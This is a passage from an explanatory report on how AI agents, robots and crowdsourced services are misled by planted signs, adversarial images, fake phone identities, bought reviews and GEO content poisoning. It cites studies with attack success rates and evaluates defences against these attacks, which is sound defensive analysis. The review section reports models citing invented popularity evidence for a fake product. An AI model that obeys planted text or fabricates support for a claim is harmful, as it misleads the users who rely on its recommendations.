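The method also stops robots from following genuine notices. In their example, a hospital robot on its way to a nurse station sees a notice that the station has closed and that deliveries should go elsewhere. The robot is not allowed to follow the notice, whether it is a trick, out of date or genuine. If the station really is closed, the robot needs a new signed mission from a person.

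That may be acceptable in a hospital, where staff can answer. *CHAI* argues that authentication fails in open places such as streets and disaster zones, because it assumes that the agent knows in advance everyone who may give it instructions. Road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs cannot digitally sign a message to each passing car, and automated vehicles already have trouble understanding them.

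### Judging whether an instruction fits

*CHAI* recommends that agents judge whether an instruction fits, but does not test the idea. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* presents a system that does this with three calls to the model. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second classifies them as helpful or misleading by comparing them with the user's request and a set of safety rules. The third makes a plan that either follows the sign or disregards it.

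The researchers tested the defence on the picture-editing agent with GPT-4o, using seven styles of planted text. Misleading text succeeded in less than 6% of cases for every style, compared with 29% for the most effective style without the defence. The agent respected more than 80% of the legitimate notices.

The results for GPT-5 show why both numbers are necessary. Without the defence, misleading text never worked on the agent, but it also respected only 3.7% of the legitimate notices because it ignored almost all text in pictures. With the three steps, misleading text still never worked, and the agent respected 97% of the notices. The method worked less well with a small DeepSeek model, which respected only 38%.

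Picture editing is very different from driving, and a copyright notice is easier to judge than a handwritten detour sign. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a robot arm, on edited street photographs and in a simulated drone landing. The unprotected arm ignored a warning about wet paint and, in another demonstration, refused a legitimate request because of the words on a nearby artwork. The protected arm handled both situations correctly. In the drone example, the system detected people on a roof and rejected a sign that called the roof safe. These single examples show that the method can work on such tasks, but they don't give a success rate.

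The method needs three model calls instead of one, and the researchers acknowledge that the delay could be a problem for a moving car. The second step also has to read the text it is judging, so a planted instruction can influence the judgement too. The separate check in the fruit-sorting test had the same weakness, and some notes got past it.

A developer could combine signed missions with the agent's judgement by locking details that a stranger never needs to change, such as the recipient of a parcel, and leaving road closures and hazards to judgement. It would also make sense to let an unverified sign make the agent more cautious but never give it new permissions. A false warning could still keep a robot standing still. In simulations by Li and colleagues, planted text that made legitimate tasks look dangerous cut the rate of successful planning by 57% with GPT-4o and 77% with Qwen3-VL.

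### False signals and robots without a written plan

All three answers assume that the camera works properly and that the mistake happens afterwards. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish such mistakes from attacks that corrupt the sensor's signal, for example with light or sound. When the agent correctly reads a real notice, the defender has to limit what the notice can change. Rules about who may give orders don't help against a false signal, which the defender has to counter by making the sensing more reliable.

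False signals are a particular concern for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written request directly into movements. Many other robots first produce a plan in words, which a second program can inspect, but these models may produce no such plan. Without a plan, a defender can still check the movements against limits on speed, force or area, but it's harder to tell whether they serve the right purpose.

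Errors can also build up. A false image leads to a wrong movement, which changes what the camera sees and so affects the next movement. A small error in one image can therefore take a robot arm far from its intended path. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes altered images that instead make a robot freeze and ignore further instructions.

Liu and colleagues collected 58 studies of attacks on robots and related systems that use large AI models, and half of them involve the senses. Few of these attacks have been tested convincingly outside a computer, where distance, lighting and the robot's movement can spoil them. Both surveys list the 2025 study *Phantom Menace* as dealing directly with false signals to the sensors of vision-language-action robots. Liu and colleagues recommend that future tests measure not only whether the model's output changed, but also how far the robot leaves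 its path, whether it collides with anything and how long the defence takes to react.

One experiment in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* suggests that corrupted images need a separate defence. The researchers, who had full access to the model they were attacking, added faint digital noise to pictures. The noise made the picture-editing agent follow misleading goals in 85–94% of cases. The three-step judging system had worked well against readable text, but it reduced this rate only to 34–56%. Ordinary image compression, which removes fine detail, reduced it to 3–8%. Someone standing in front of a robot can't edit its camera's pixels this way, so these rates don't predict the risk to a robot in use.

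## Phone traffic and location reports

Unlike a sticker, which has to fool only one camera, the phone data used to fake a traffic jam has to outweigh the data from all the other phones on the road. This is hard unless one person can pose as many phone users.

### From positions to a traffic estimate

Services differ in the details, but Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025), in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, describe the general process:

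1. Each phone regularly sends its position, its speed and the time, along with an identifier for the user.
2. Software matches the position to a stretch of road.
3. The server combines the speeds reported from that stretch over the last few minutes, often with historical data.
4. The route planner converts the speeds into travel times and looks for the fastest route.

If a route consists of stretches with lengths L₁, L₂, … and estimated speeds v₁, v₂, …, its travel time is

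T = L₁/v₁ + L₂/v₂ + …

A two-kilometre stretch takes 2.4 minutes at 50 km/h and 12 minutes at 10 km/h. If the estimated speed for that stretch falls from 50 to 10 km/h, the planner will switch to a detour that adds less than 9.6 minutes.

A dispatch service mainly needs to know which drivers are nearby. It may offer a job to the closest driver or to the first one in a queue. Neither method averages reports from many drivers, so one false position can be enough to win a job.

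Faking a position is easy, since the phone just sends the server some numbers, but identities are harder to get. The server limits how much each phone or account can influence a traffic estimate, so an attacker needs many of them to change the estimate for a busy road. Most defences therefore try either to make identities harder to get or to recognise when one party controls many of them.

### The Waze experiments

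*Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) describes the first published experiment of this kind, which took place at the Technion in Haifa. The researchers used simulated phones to create a false traffic jam on Waze, which then had more than 50 million users. The false jam made Waze switch its recommendation from a 1.5-kilometre route that took three minutes to a 1.6-kilometre route that took four.

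The team stayed on campus roads to limit the effect on other drivers. Real Waze users also drove there, which made the result more convincing but the test less isolated. The team did not test false road closures because they thought the risk to real drivers was too great.

Wang, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then worked on a larger scale. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015, presented at a conference in 2016), they replaced the simulated phones with much lighter programs and ran 1,000 false vehicles on one ordinary server. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested traffic signs.) On roads without other Waze users, a single false vehicle was enough to create a jam. This worked on three roads in Texas and on 18 others in five more US states and British Columbia. Waze also diverted a test user around a false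 jam.

The team could place false reports of accidents and hazards on Waze at any location it tried. Waze removes a report if enough other drivers say the event is not there, but on an empty road there are no other drivers to do this. Google Maps copied false accidents, construction work and objects on the road from Waze without checking them, but it did not copy false traffic jams. An agent that finds the same accident on both maps may therefore be relying on a single report.

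The Santa Barbara researchers took more precautions than the Technion team. They submitted their plans to the university's ethics board, used remote roads in the early hours, and continuously scanned the surrounding miles for other Waze users. They ended two tests because somebody came near. But the scan covered only Waze users, so it would have missed a driver using Google Maps, where some of the false events also appeared.

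### What the services changed

*Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the study by the same team, describes Waze's response. By October 2015 the app sent a phone's position only while its user was driving, and it hid where trips began and ended. The researchers estimate that this cut the location data available to an attacker to about a tenth. After a news story in April 2016, Waze began working with the researchers. It added verification by text message and removed a detail that could be used to recognise the same driver on different trips. The researchers still got a false account through the text-message check.

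Most of these changes protect drivers' privacy. The experiments had also shown that false vehicles could follow a real user, though the team tested this only on its own devices. The changes do much less to verify that a reported jam exists.

There is little public information about what has happened since then. Söderhäll and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no commercial navigation service had introduced any way to prevent or detect fake contributors. That is probably too strong, since text-message verification is a weak form of prevention. Companies also have good reason to keep their filters secret, and outsiders can't easily test them without risking harm to real drivers. So although the Waze experiments are good evidence of how such a service can fail, they are weak evidence of how easily today's apps would fail.

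### How much a false jam costs drivers

Because of these risks, Söderhäll's team measured the effect on drivers in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours. Half the vehicles used a simplified navigation service. The team ran 54 attacks at different places and times of day, each lasting 20 to 60 minutes.

The fake users made up about 3% of the service's users, but on average they made up 76% of those on the roads under attack. The attacks worked because a small number of fake users can dominate an estimate when they all report from the same few roads.

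Drivers who changed route to avoid the false jam took 20% longer on average over the part of the journey that changed. Drivers who stayed on the affected roads saw no clear change. In some of the morning rush-hour attacks, diverted drivers lost less time in traffic than they would have otherwise.

The simulated service had no filter against fakes and no historical data, and it estimated each road's speed by taking a mean. A real service would probably do better.

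### Means, medians and quiet roads

The mean is the sum of the reported speeds divided by the number of reports, so every false report shifts it. The median is the middle value when the reports are sorted by speed, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The table shows three false reports of 5 km/h, first on a busy road and then on a quiet one. The real cars on both roads are all travelling at 50 km/h.

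| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Busy road: 7 real, 3 false | 36.5 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Quiet road: 1 real, 3 false | 16.25 km/h | 5 km/h |

The median is exactly right on the busy road, while the mean suggests slow traffic. Both are badly wrong on the quiet road, and the median is worse because it follows the majority. A median would not have protected the service in the Ingolstadt simulation either, at least in a typical attack, because most users on the target roads were fake.

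Wang and colleagues inferred from their tests that Waze used an average that gave extra weight to the larger group of vehicles. Such a rule falls between a mean and a median, and it has the same weakness when the larger group is false. Filters that discard unusual reports share this weakness. Söderhäll and colleagues give the example of Sboing, a navigation service that rejects reports far from the others. If there are enough false reports, they form their own cluster and the filter accepts them.

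A service can refuse to reroute anyone on the evidence of two or three phones, but it will then miss some real jams on minor roads. That may be acceptable for a commuter app, because a missed jam on a quiet road misleads few drivers. An ambulance dispatcher may need a second source of information about the same road.

### Making identities expensive

Device attestation is a provenance check on the phone and its software. In outline, it works like this:

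1. The server sends the phone a random number that it has not used before.
2. A protected part of the phone, or the manufacturer's own server, signs this number together with a statement about the device and the app.
3. The service checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and rejects or discounts reports that fail.

A program that imitates a phone should not be able to produce the signature, and an old signature does not match the new number. These checks would have been a serious obstacle for the false vehicles in the Santa Barbara experiments. But attestation "does not prove physical location" (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Eyes on the Road*), and someone with many genuine phones can pass the test with each of them. Attestation can also shut out honest people with old or modified phones, so a service may prefer to give their reports less weight instead of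 rejecting them.

Mobile carriers could help verify identity and location. Ben Sinai and colleagues suggest linking each account to a verified phone number, at a small one-time cost to the service per user. They also suggest checking a phone's reported position against the mobile mast it is using, at random times. A mast covers too large an area to confirm which street a phone is on, but the check would expose a phone that falsely reports being in another city. An attacker would then need many SIM cards and equipment to run them near the target. The team considers carrier data the most secure of the options it examined, although carriers might charge for it.

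Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, propose a stricter version in which the service ties each reporting device to one person through its SIM and handset identity numbers. They expect this to work well against simulated phones, but it would require several companies to cooperate and share potentially private data. They also propose checking whether a phone's motion-sensor readings, internet address and mobile masts match its reported journey. An attacker can falsify all of these, but has to keep them consistent with one another.

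Rate limits cap how much each account can report. If the limit is r reports an hour and someone wants to send R, they need at least R/r accounts. If each account costs p, the total is

cost = p × R/r

Halving a per-account rate limit doubles what an attacker must spend on accounts, but if accounts are free, the attacker still spends nothing. Rate limits are therefore much more effective when combined with attestation or carrier checks than on their own. Tavori and colleagues add that an attacker can spread reports over many accounts and over time.

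Attackers can also manipulate trust scores. Waze told users that their reports would carry more weight as they reached higher levels, and the Technion team's simulated drivers were able to earn a better rating. Raponi and colleagues warn that devices controlled by one person can raise one another's scores.

### Proximity graphs

The Santa Barbara team's own defence uses the fact that real phones sometimes pass close to one another. A simulated phone never passes anything. The defence turns this difference into a ranking in five steps:

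1. **Two phones prove that they met.** The server picks two phones that report being close together. It tells one to broadcast a random text as the name of a Wi-Fi network, and the other must send back the text it hears. Wi-Fi has a short range, so a correct answer shows that the phones really were near each other.
2. **The server records the meeting.** In a graph, each device is a point and each pair of devices that has met is joined by a line. Repeated meetings give the line more weight.
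3. **Trust starts from known points.** These are a few public Wi-Fi access points, for instance in hotels or cafés, whose locations the service already knows.
4. **Trust spreads along the lines.** In each round, every device passes its trust to the devices it has met, in proportion to the weight of each line. A phone that has met one driver three times and another once passes three quarters of its trust to the first and one quarter to the second.
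5. **The server ranks the devices.** After a limited number of rounds, it divides each device's trust by the total weight of its lines. The devices with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

If wᵤᵥ is the weight of the line between devices u and v, and dᵤ is the total weight of all of u's lines, then the trust that v has after the next round is

Tₖ₊₁(v) = Σᵤ Tₖ(u) × wᵤᵥ/dᵤ

and its final score is T(v)/dᵥ. The ranking method, SybilRank, comes from social networks, and one with tens of millions of users has put it into service.

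An attacker can fabricate any number of meetings between software fakes, but can connect them to everyone else only by carrying a real phone past other people. Little trust passes through that connection, so the fakes form an isolated cluster with low scores.

In a road test, Wi-Fi contact between moving cars was reliable enough at short range. At an average of 65 mph, the exchange succeeded 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, but less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Phones would need to make this exchange only occasionally, because a proof of meeting could stay valid for months.

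The researchers tested the ranking in a simulation with 10,000 real users. They measured its accuracy with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen fake ranks below a randomly chosen real user. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Real phones behind the fakes | Number of fakes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | above 0.983 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.95 |
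| 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| about 500 | 1,000 | about 0.5 |

The results with one phone are impressive because the simulation allowed it up to 50,000 recorded meetings, or five for every real user. Hiding 1,000 fakes took about 500 real phones, each of which someone would have to carry past other drivers. That requirement puts the attack out of reach for most pranksters.

The simulation used an artificial graph because the team found no suitable public data on individual people's movements, and the researchers do not expect a real city to give exactly the same numbers. A ranking with a high AUC can also still lead to many mistakes. To count errors, the team marked the lowest-ranked 10% of the 11,000 accounts as fake. That is 1,100 accounts, but only 1,000 were fake, so even a perfect ranking would mislabel 100 of the 10,000 real users. The same 1% error rate in a service with 50 million real users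 would affect 500,000 people.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend mild, temporary measures for suspicious accounts, such as giving their reports less weight. A new user could lift the restriction by driving once and meeting a few other phones. In their 2018 study, they also tested a second ranking algorithm, SybilSCAR, which scored above 0.9 with one real phone and above 0.8 with 100, so the defence does not depend on one algorithm. They told Waze about the idea, but there is no public sign that Waze adopted it.

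The graph would not mark a cart like Weckert's as false, because its phones could have exchanged Wi-Fi messages with passing cars. The method can show that a phone has been near other people, but not that it is in its own car.

Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, in *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, also propose vetting contributors by verifying that they are physically present, but the cart was physically present.

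### Comparing journeys

Phones in the same cart all make the same journey. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Khan, Utsho and Jahan, 2026) applies this idea to vehicles that broadcast their positions to one another by radio. Roadside units check and sign each vehicle's track, and a central server then compares the tracks in pairs using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one track and a dog along the other, and both can change speed but neither can turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let them both finish.

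Software then groups the vehicles whose tracks are unusually close together. In the researchers' experiments, this method found 99% of the fakes in areas with little traffic and reduced false alarms by about 72% compared with earlier methods. It detected slightly fewer fakes than those methods in dense traffic, where real vehicles often follow one another along the same road.

A map service could apply the same principle without accusing anyone, by counting any group of phones that moves along one track as a single vehicle. This would be correct for a bus carrying dozens of passengers' phones, and it would greatly reduce the influence of the cart. The method is less promising against software that invents a separate journey for each fake phone. Tavori and colleagues warn that such traces can look normal, and that a parade or a storm can make genuine traffic look suspicious.

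With connected vehicles, nearby receivers can also look for signs that several identities share one radio chip. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) points out that all the false identities of one malicious vehicle transmit from the same chip. A navigation server can't make this check because it receives phone reports over the internet and has no radio signal to examine.

### Looking at the road

Every defence so far relies on information about the phones. Tavori's team at Columbia University instead compares the traffic estimate with New York City's street cameras, more than 200 of which were active in Manhattan. Software counts the vehicles in each camera's pictures every 15 seconds and learns how the count at that place normally relates to the congestion level reported by TomTom, a commercial traffic service. In simplified form, the system calculates

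mismatch = reported congestion − congestion expected from the camera count

and raises an alert if the mismatch is large and lasts. A real jam fills the picture with cars. A false one turns the map red while the street stays as it was.

Tavori and colleagues added false congestion to real traffic data and detected 91.5% of moderate manipulations and about 99% of stronger ones. Where a camera was missing, cameras at neighbouring junctions still gave a usable signal about 97% of the time. They presented the work in August 2026, according to their conference page.

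This approach should work against software fakes, a cart of real phones and a crowd of marchers, because it tests the reading regardless of its source. It is also harder to defeat from a distance. The comparison is only useful if the two sources are independent. Accident reports on Waze and Google Maps were not independent, because the two services shared them. The main practical limit is camera coverage. Manhattan has unusually many cameras, but the empty rural roads where one false vehicle could create a jam usually have none. Raponi and colleagues suggest also using traffic lights, street lamps and devices that count axles, but they expect high costs and some risk to privacy.

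### Drivers who game dispatch systems

The best-documented cases of faked phone locations involve people trying to earn a living. In January 2018, Uber removed a couple of dozen drivers in Los Angeles for using apps that faked their locations. According to LAist's *Uber deactivates dozens of drivers for cheating on LAX rides* (2018), these apps held a driver's place in the airport's virtual queue and pushed other drivers down the list. The drivers needed no expertise because someone else had written the apps.

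Spoofing can also work with a phone that reports its true location. InsideHook's *Exploring the Airport Secrets of Rideshare Drivers* relays an account of drivers who paid someone to stay at the airport with a second phone, which kept their place in one company's queue while they drove elsewhere for another.

In 2020, drivers for Amazon's delivery service Flex found smartphones hanging in trees outside Whole Foods shops and Amazon delivery stations around Chicago. Drivers in Las Vegas and the Washington area also reported mysterious phones near Whole Foods shops. Roberts (2020), in *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees*, called this a desperate measure to earn a few dollars. Flex could locate a phone to within about 20 feet and offered urgent jobs to the nearest driver first, so a phone by the shop's door received the offer before drivers in cars a block away. The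 people behind the scheme had linked these phones to their own and were waiting nearby.

Leaving a phone near a shop scores about 2 points on the five-factor rating, for up to a week of preparation and less than a day of access. These drivers also used monitoring software, and if that requires a proficient person, the total is still only 5. Both scores count as high feasibility.

Other drivers have manipulated fares by sending no data. Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* cites a local television report that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together several times a night. The apparent shortage raised fares, and the drivers then came back online. Lior Zalmanson of the University of Haifa, quoted by Good Morning America, said his team had found drivers coordinating in similar ways in 2016 and 2017.

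| Method | Position sent | What the service wrongly concluded |
|---|---|---|
| False-location app | False | The driver is waiting at the airport |
| Second phone at the airport | True | The driver is waiting at the airport |
| Phone in a tree | True | The driver is at the shop's door |
| Switching off together | None | Few drivers are available |

Attestation and carrier checks can help against the false-location apps, though both can miss a genuine phone that reports a false position. They do nothing against the other three methods. As with the manipulated cargo tracker, the device's location is only a proxy for what the dispatcher needs, which is the location of a driver who is ready to work.

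One response is to punish drivers. Uber says in a notice about Seattle-Tacoma airport that it may close a driver's account after a series of warnings about location manipulation and other fraud. Warnings give a driver with a faulty phone a chance to explain, but they also let cheating drivers continue for a while.

It can be more effective to remove the advantage of being close to a shop. A person familiar with Amazon's system told Bloomberg that a few lines of code could stop offers going to anyone waiting in a shop's car park while still sending them to other drivers within a few miles. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted* reported in September 2020 that drivers several miles away were suddenly receiving more work, and that the phones near one shop had disappeared. Amazon declined to say whether it had stopped the scheme, so the evidence for a fix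 is indirect. Giving work to drivers further away also makes deliveries slower. When Amazon designed the system, its executives discussed spreading the work more widely but put speed first.

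## Reviews, business listings and online shops

Assistants that recommend or buy things depend heavily on reviews. Reviews are harder to check than positions, because no instrument can measure whether a reviewer liked a product, whereas a street camera can show that a reported traffic jam does not exist. Some assistants only suggest a restaurant or product, while others also order the product and pay for it.

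### How reviews reach an assistant

The process usually has four steps:

1. The user asks for something, often vaguely ("a good fitness tracker").
2. The assistant searches the web or opens a shop's site, and collects the top pages or listings.
3. A language model reads the prices, star ratings, numbers of ratings, review text and sellers' descriptions.
4. The model writes a ranked recommendation or picks one product to buy.

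Fraud aimed at people reaches the assistant at the second step, because the assistant reads the same pages they do. Luo and Chen (*One Polluted Page Is Enough*, 2026) ran a Chinese web search for each of 225 products. In 52.4% of the searches, the top result was a forum, blog or similar page where anyone with an account can post.

A fake review gives an agent false evidence about what the user asked, without instructing it to do anything. Requiring signed instructions, which can protect a delivery robot, therefore does not help against fake reviews.

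### How ratings and claims move a choice

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products at a time and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and numbers of ratings. They fitted the agents' choices to a standard formula:

P(agent picks product j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Uⱼ = a × rating + b × ln(number of ratings) − c × ln(price) + other terms

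U is the product's attractiveness to the model, and the other terms cover its position on the page, tags such as "Sponsored", and the product itself. All three models preferred products with higher ratings and more ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied widely between models. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from 10 ratings to 100 helps a product as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This follows more from the choice of formula than from the data, but if the formula is roughly right, a batch of fake reviews helps most when a product has hardly any real ones.

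The models were also erratic. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 28.7% of trials. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought different products and favoured the top row of the page instead of the bottom. An operator therefore has to measure again how an agent responds to ratings after each update.

People respond much less than AI agents to cues such as ratings and "best seller" labels. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products in more than 80,000 trials, and gave the same pairs to 30 people. A higher rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and a nudge such as "best seller" made them 9.9 points more likely. Across ratings, prices, viewing order and nudges, the effects on agents reached more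 than 90 points. Choosing the better-rated of two similar products is sensible if the ratings are honest, but a stronger response to ratings also makes a bought rating worth more to the seller.

A seller can also influence an agent without any fake customers, by adding a sentence to the product description. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a claim to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the claim when it costs g percent more, then

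price equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

Six of the claims and wordings each won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. The claims included "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", which the AI model could not verify.

Buecheler and colleagues point out that responding to such a claim can be rational, since a real best-seller may well be better. Their main reference model was GPT-4o, which is old, so the spread of prices matters more than the exact figures. A test that only counts how often a claim wins will miss most of the difference between a weak claim and a strong one.

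### Buying reviews

Sellers recruit fake reviewers fairly openly. *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project (Osborne, 2026), describes black markets on Facebook and other platforms where businesses offer free products or commissions in return for five-star reviews. Specialised websites run similar operations using people or bots. Buyers of fake reviews range from overseas sellers of low-quality goods on Amazon to Canadian professional practices that want better Google reviews.

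When the reward for a review is a free product, the reviewer typically buys the item and gets the money back. The seller therefore pays for the item, delivery, the marketplace's fee and any commission, which may total a few dollars for a cheap gadget.

Fake reviews change a product's average rating more when it has fewer honest reviews. Twenty fake five-star reviews raise a 3.5-star average to 4.25 for a product with 20 honest reviews, but only to about 3.51 for one with 2,000. Fake reviews are therefore much more cost-effective for new products, which are also the products an assistant knows least about.

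Generative AI makes fake reviews even cheaper to produce. Some Chinese merchants now pass off AI-generated pictures as buyers' photographs, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Buyer Reviews Mislead Consumers on Chinese E-Commerce Platforms* (2026). Buyers' photographs used to be moderately good evidence that somebody had received the product.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO), a newer trade, shapes web content so that AI models find and recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but some firms flood the web with invented reviews and articles. China Media Project (2026) reports that Chinese shopping sites openly sell three-month GEO subscriptions for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan, or about $520 to $4,765. One provider told the state broadcaster CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform.

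CCTV's demonstration in March 2026 suggests that the salesman's promise was realistic. At the broadcaster's request, an industry insider used purchased software to invent the Apollo-9, a health wristband with "quantum entanglement sensing", along with reviews by fictitious customers and experts. A popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several were recommending it three days later. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that the same investigation found companies using GEO to mass-produce promotional articles for AI systems to retrieve.

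The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still received recommendations for the wristband the day after the programme, though most chatbots later stated that it was not real. Few fake products will be exposed on national television, so this correction may not be typical.

Buying reviews or a GEO subscription scores about 1 point in the five-factor rating, for up to a week of waiting. It needs no skill, secrets, special equipment or physical access, so it is among the most feasible attacks in any of the categories covered so far. (The score is again an estimate.)

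### What removal figures can show

Platforms remove millions of fake reviews a year. Google reported blocking or removing more than 240 million reviews that broke its rules in 2024, up from 170 million in 2023, and removing more than 12 million fake business profiles. Amazon said it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. The review site Trustpilot removed 4.5 million that year. The companies count different things. Google's total, for example, also includes reviews that broke its rules against abuse and irrelevant content.

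None of these figures shows how many fakes remain. If a platform removes R fakes and this is a share c of all those that people posted, the number left is

R × (1 − c) / c

After a platform removes 100 million fakes, about 11 million remain if it caught 90% of all fakes, and 100 million remain if it caught half. Platforms do not know what share they catch, because nobody can count the fakes that escape detection. A rise in removals could mean better detection, more fraud, or both.

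### False businesses on the map

The same problem affects the best study of fake map listings. *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017), by a team from the University of California, San Diego, and Google, examined more than 100,000 listings that had appeared on the map between June 2014 and September 2015 before Google suspended them. The study is old, but it has not been repeated on the same scale with a platform's internal data.

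Locksmiths made up 25.7% of these listings. A typical fake locksmith had a local-looking address and phone number, quoted a low price by phone and demanded much more once the job was done. With hotels and restaurants, the business was usually real, but fraudsters had taken over its listing. They replaced the website link with their own booking page and collected a commission from each order. Customers usually still reached the right restaurant, so this fraud was harder to notice.

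Google checked new businesses by mailing a code to their address. Many fraudsters got past this check, often using one address for tens or hundreds of listings. The check still seems to have raised their costs, since Huang and colleagues found far fewer fake listings than the million-plus fake accounts spammers created on Twitter in a similar period. New listings fell from July 2015, when Google introduced another defence.

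Google stopped 84.7% of the known abusive registrations before they reached the map. The rest stayed up for a median of 8.6 days and received 0.5% of all views of business listings on Google Maps. All three figures leave out fakes that Google never found, so the true share stopped in time was probably lower and the exposure higher. The team could not estimate the number of missed fakes by checking a sample by hand, because a photograph of the street may be out of date and the only way to expose a dishonest locksmith may be to hire one.

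An assistant that books a locksmith by itself sees only the map listing, so it can't notice a warning sign that a person could, such as a van with no name on it.

### Tests with fake deals, shops and brands

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did.

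The average includes Claude Opus, which never bought the fake. If the runs were split evenly, each model made 684, and the other eight bought the fake about 42% of the time on average. With no failures in 684 runs, Claude Opus's true rate in this test would very probably be below 0.5%. The choice of model therefore mattered more than almost any defence described below. But the test used only one obvious fake, so it is weak evidence about subtler fraud.

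Agents also make many mistakes even when no one is trying to defraud them. In a test by the payment company Visa, they failed nearly half of ordinary tasks such as buying a television (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). An agent that often chooses the wrong product from honest pages will sometimes choose a fake one by accident, so a fraud test needs a comparison with honest pages. A year earlier, agents had fallen for scams in Microsoft's simulated marketplace (OECD, 2025, *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*).

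Buying from a fake shop is a more expensive mistake than buying a poor product, because the buyer may receive nothing and also give away card details. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store this Black Friday* reported in November 2026 that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and that agents often cannot tell the copies from the originals.

The firm Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. "Risky" covered copies of real retailers, revived versions of defunct ones and sellers of knock-offs. The chatbots recommended the risky shop in 57% of those answers, listed it without comment in 34% and warned the shopper away in only 9%. Small brands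 were worst affected, probably because the web contains fewer genuine pages about them. The chatbots only gave advice, so the figures do not show how many people lost money.

According to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, a fake Russell & Bromley site is more convincing because the British shoe retailer lost its own website after Next bought it in 2026. An assistant with old training data may have information about the brand but not the sale.

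British banks recorded £118.1 million in losses to purchase scams in 2025, the highest ever, according to Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*. The total covers all buyers who received nothing or something very different from what they ordered, and does not separate out purchases that involved an AI assistant.

Luo and Chen tested invented brands under more controlled conditions. They saved real search results, replaced the leading brand with a fake one in some of the saved pages, and gave the pages to 12 models. When the fake brand was in the top three results, the models recommended it for 13.3% to 73.8% of the products. A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it was in first place, but lower down it fooled models in only 1–4% of cases.

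The average also varied by product. It was 81.7% for restaurants and 22.8% for phones and computers. The models resisted best where, before seeing any pages, they broadly agreed on which real brands were good. They can name the main phone makers, but few consistently favour particular restaurants in Shenzhen.

Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the fake brand for 47.6% of the products, although Claude Opus was the only model that never bought the fake Christmas deal. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude Opus, but the tasks also differed. Unlike an obviously fake deal, a made-up brand on an otherwise genuine page contains almost no clue that it is fake, so even a model that is excellent at spotting suspicious offers can have no way of knowing that the company doesn't exist.

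Fooled models sometimes added false evidence of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both supported a fictitious screen protector by citing signs of popularity that appeared nowhere in the pages they had read. A user who asks the assistant for its reasons may therefore become more confident in the fake product.

These rates apply only when altered pages have reached the top of the results, and they don't measure how often that happens. The test also counted recommendations, not purchases, and products from an invented brand with no shop would be difficult to buy.

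### Checking reviewers and businesses

Proof of purchase is the most common provenance check on reviews. It blocks reviews from people who haven't bought the product, so each fake review requires at least one purchase. It works less well against reviewers who receive free products, because their purchases are real. As with Weckert's phones, a genuine source gives a false reading. Proof of a restaurant visit, such as a booking or a card payment, has the same strength and weakness.

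An assistant can use the verified-purchase check only where it can see the result. A marketplace may label reviews from verified purchases, but a forum post has no purchase record, and forums and blogs often come first in search results. No platform named here has published the share of its verified reviews that are fake.

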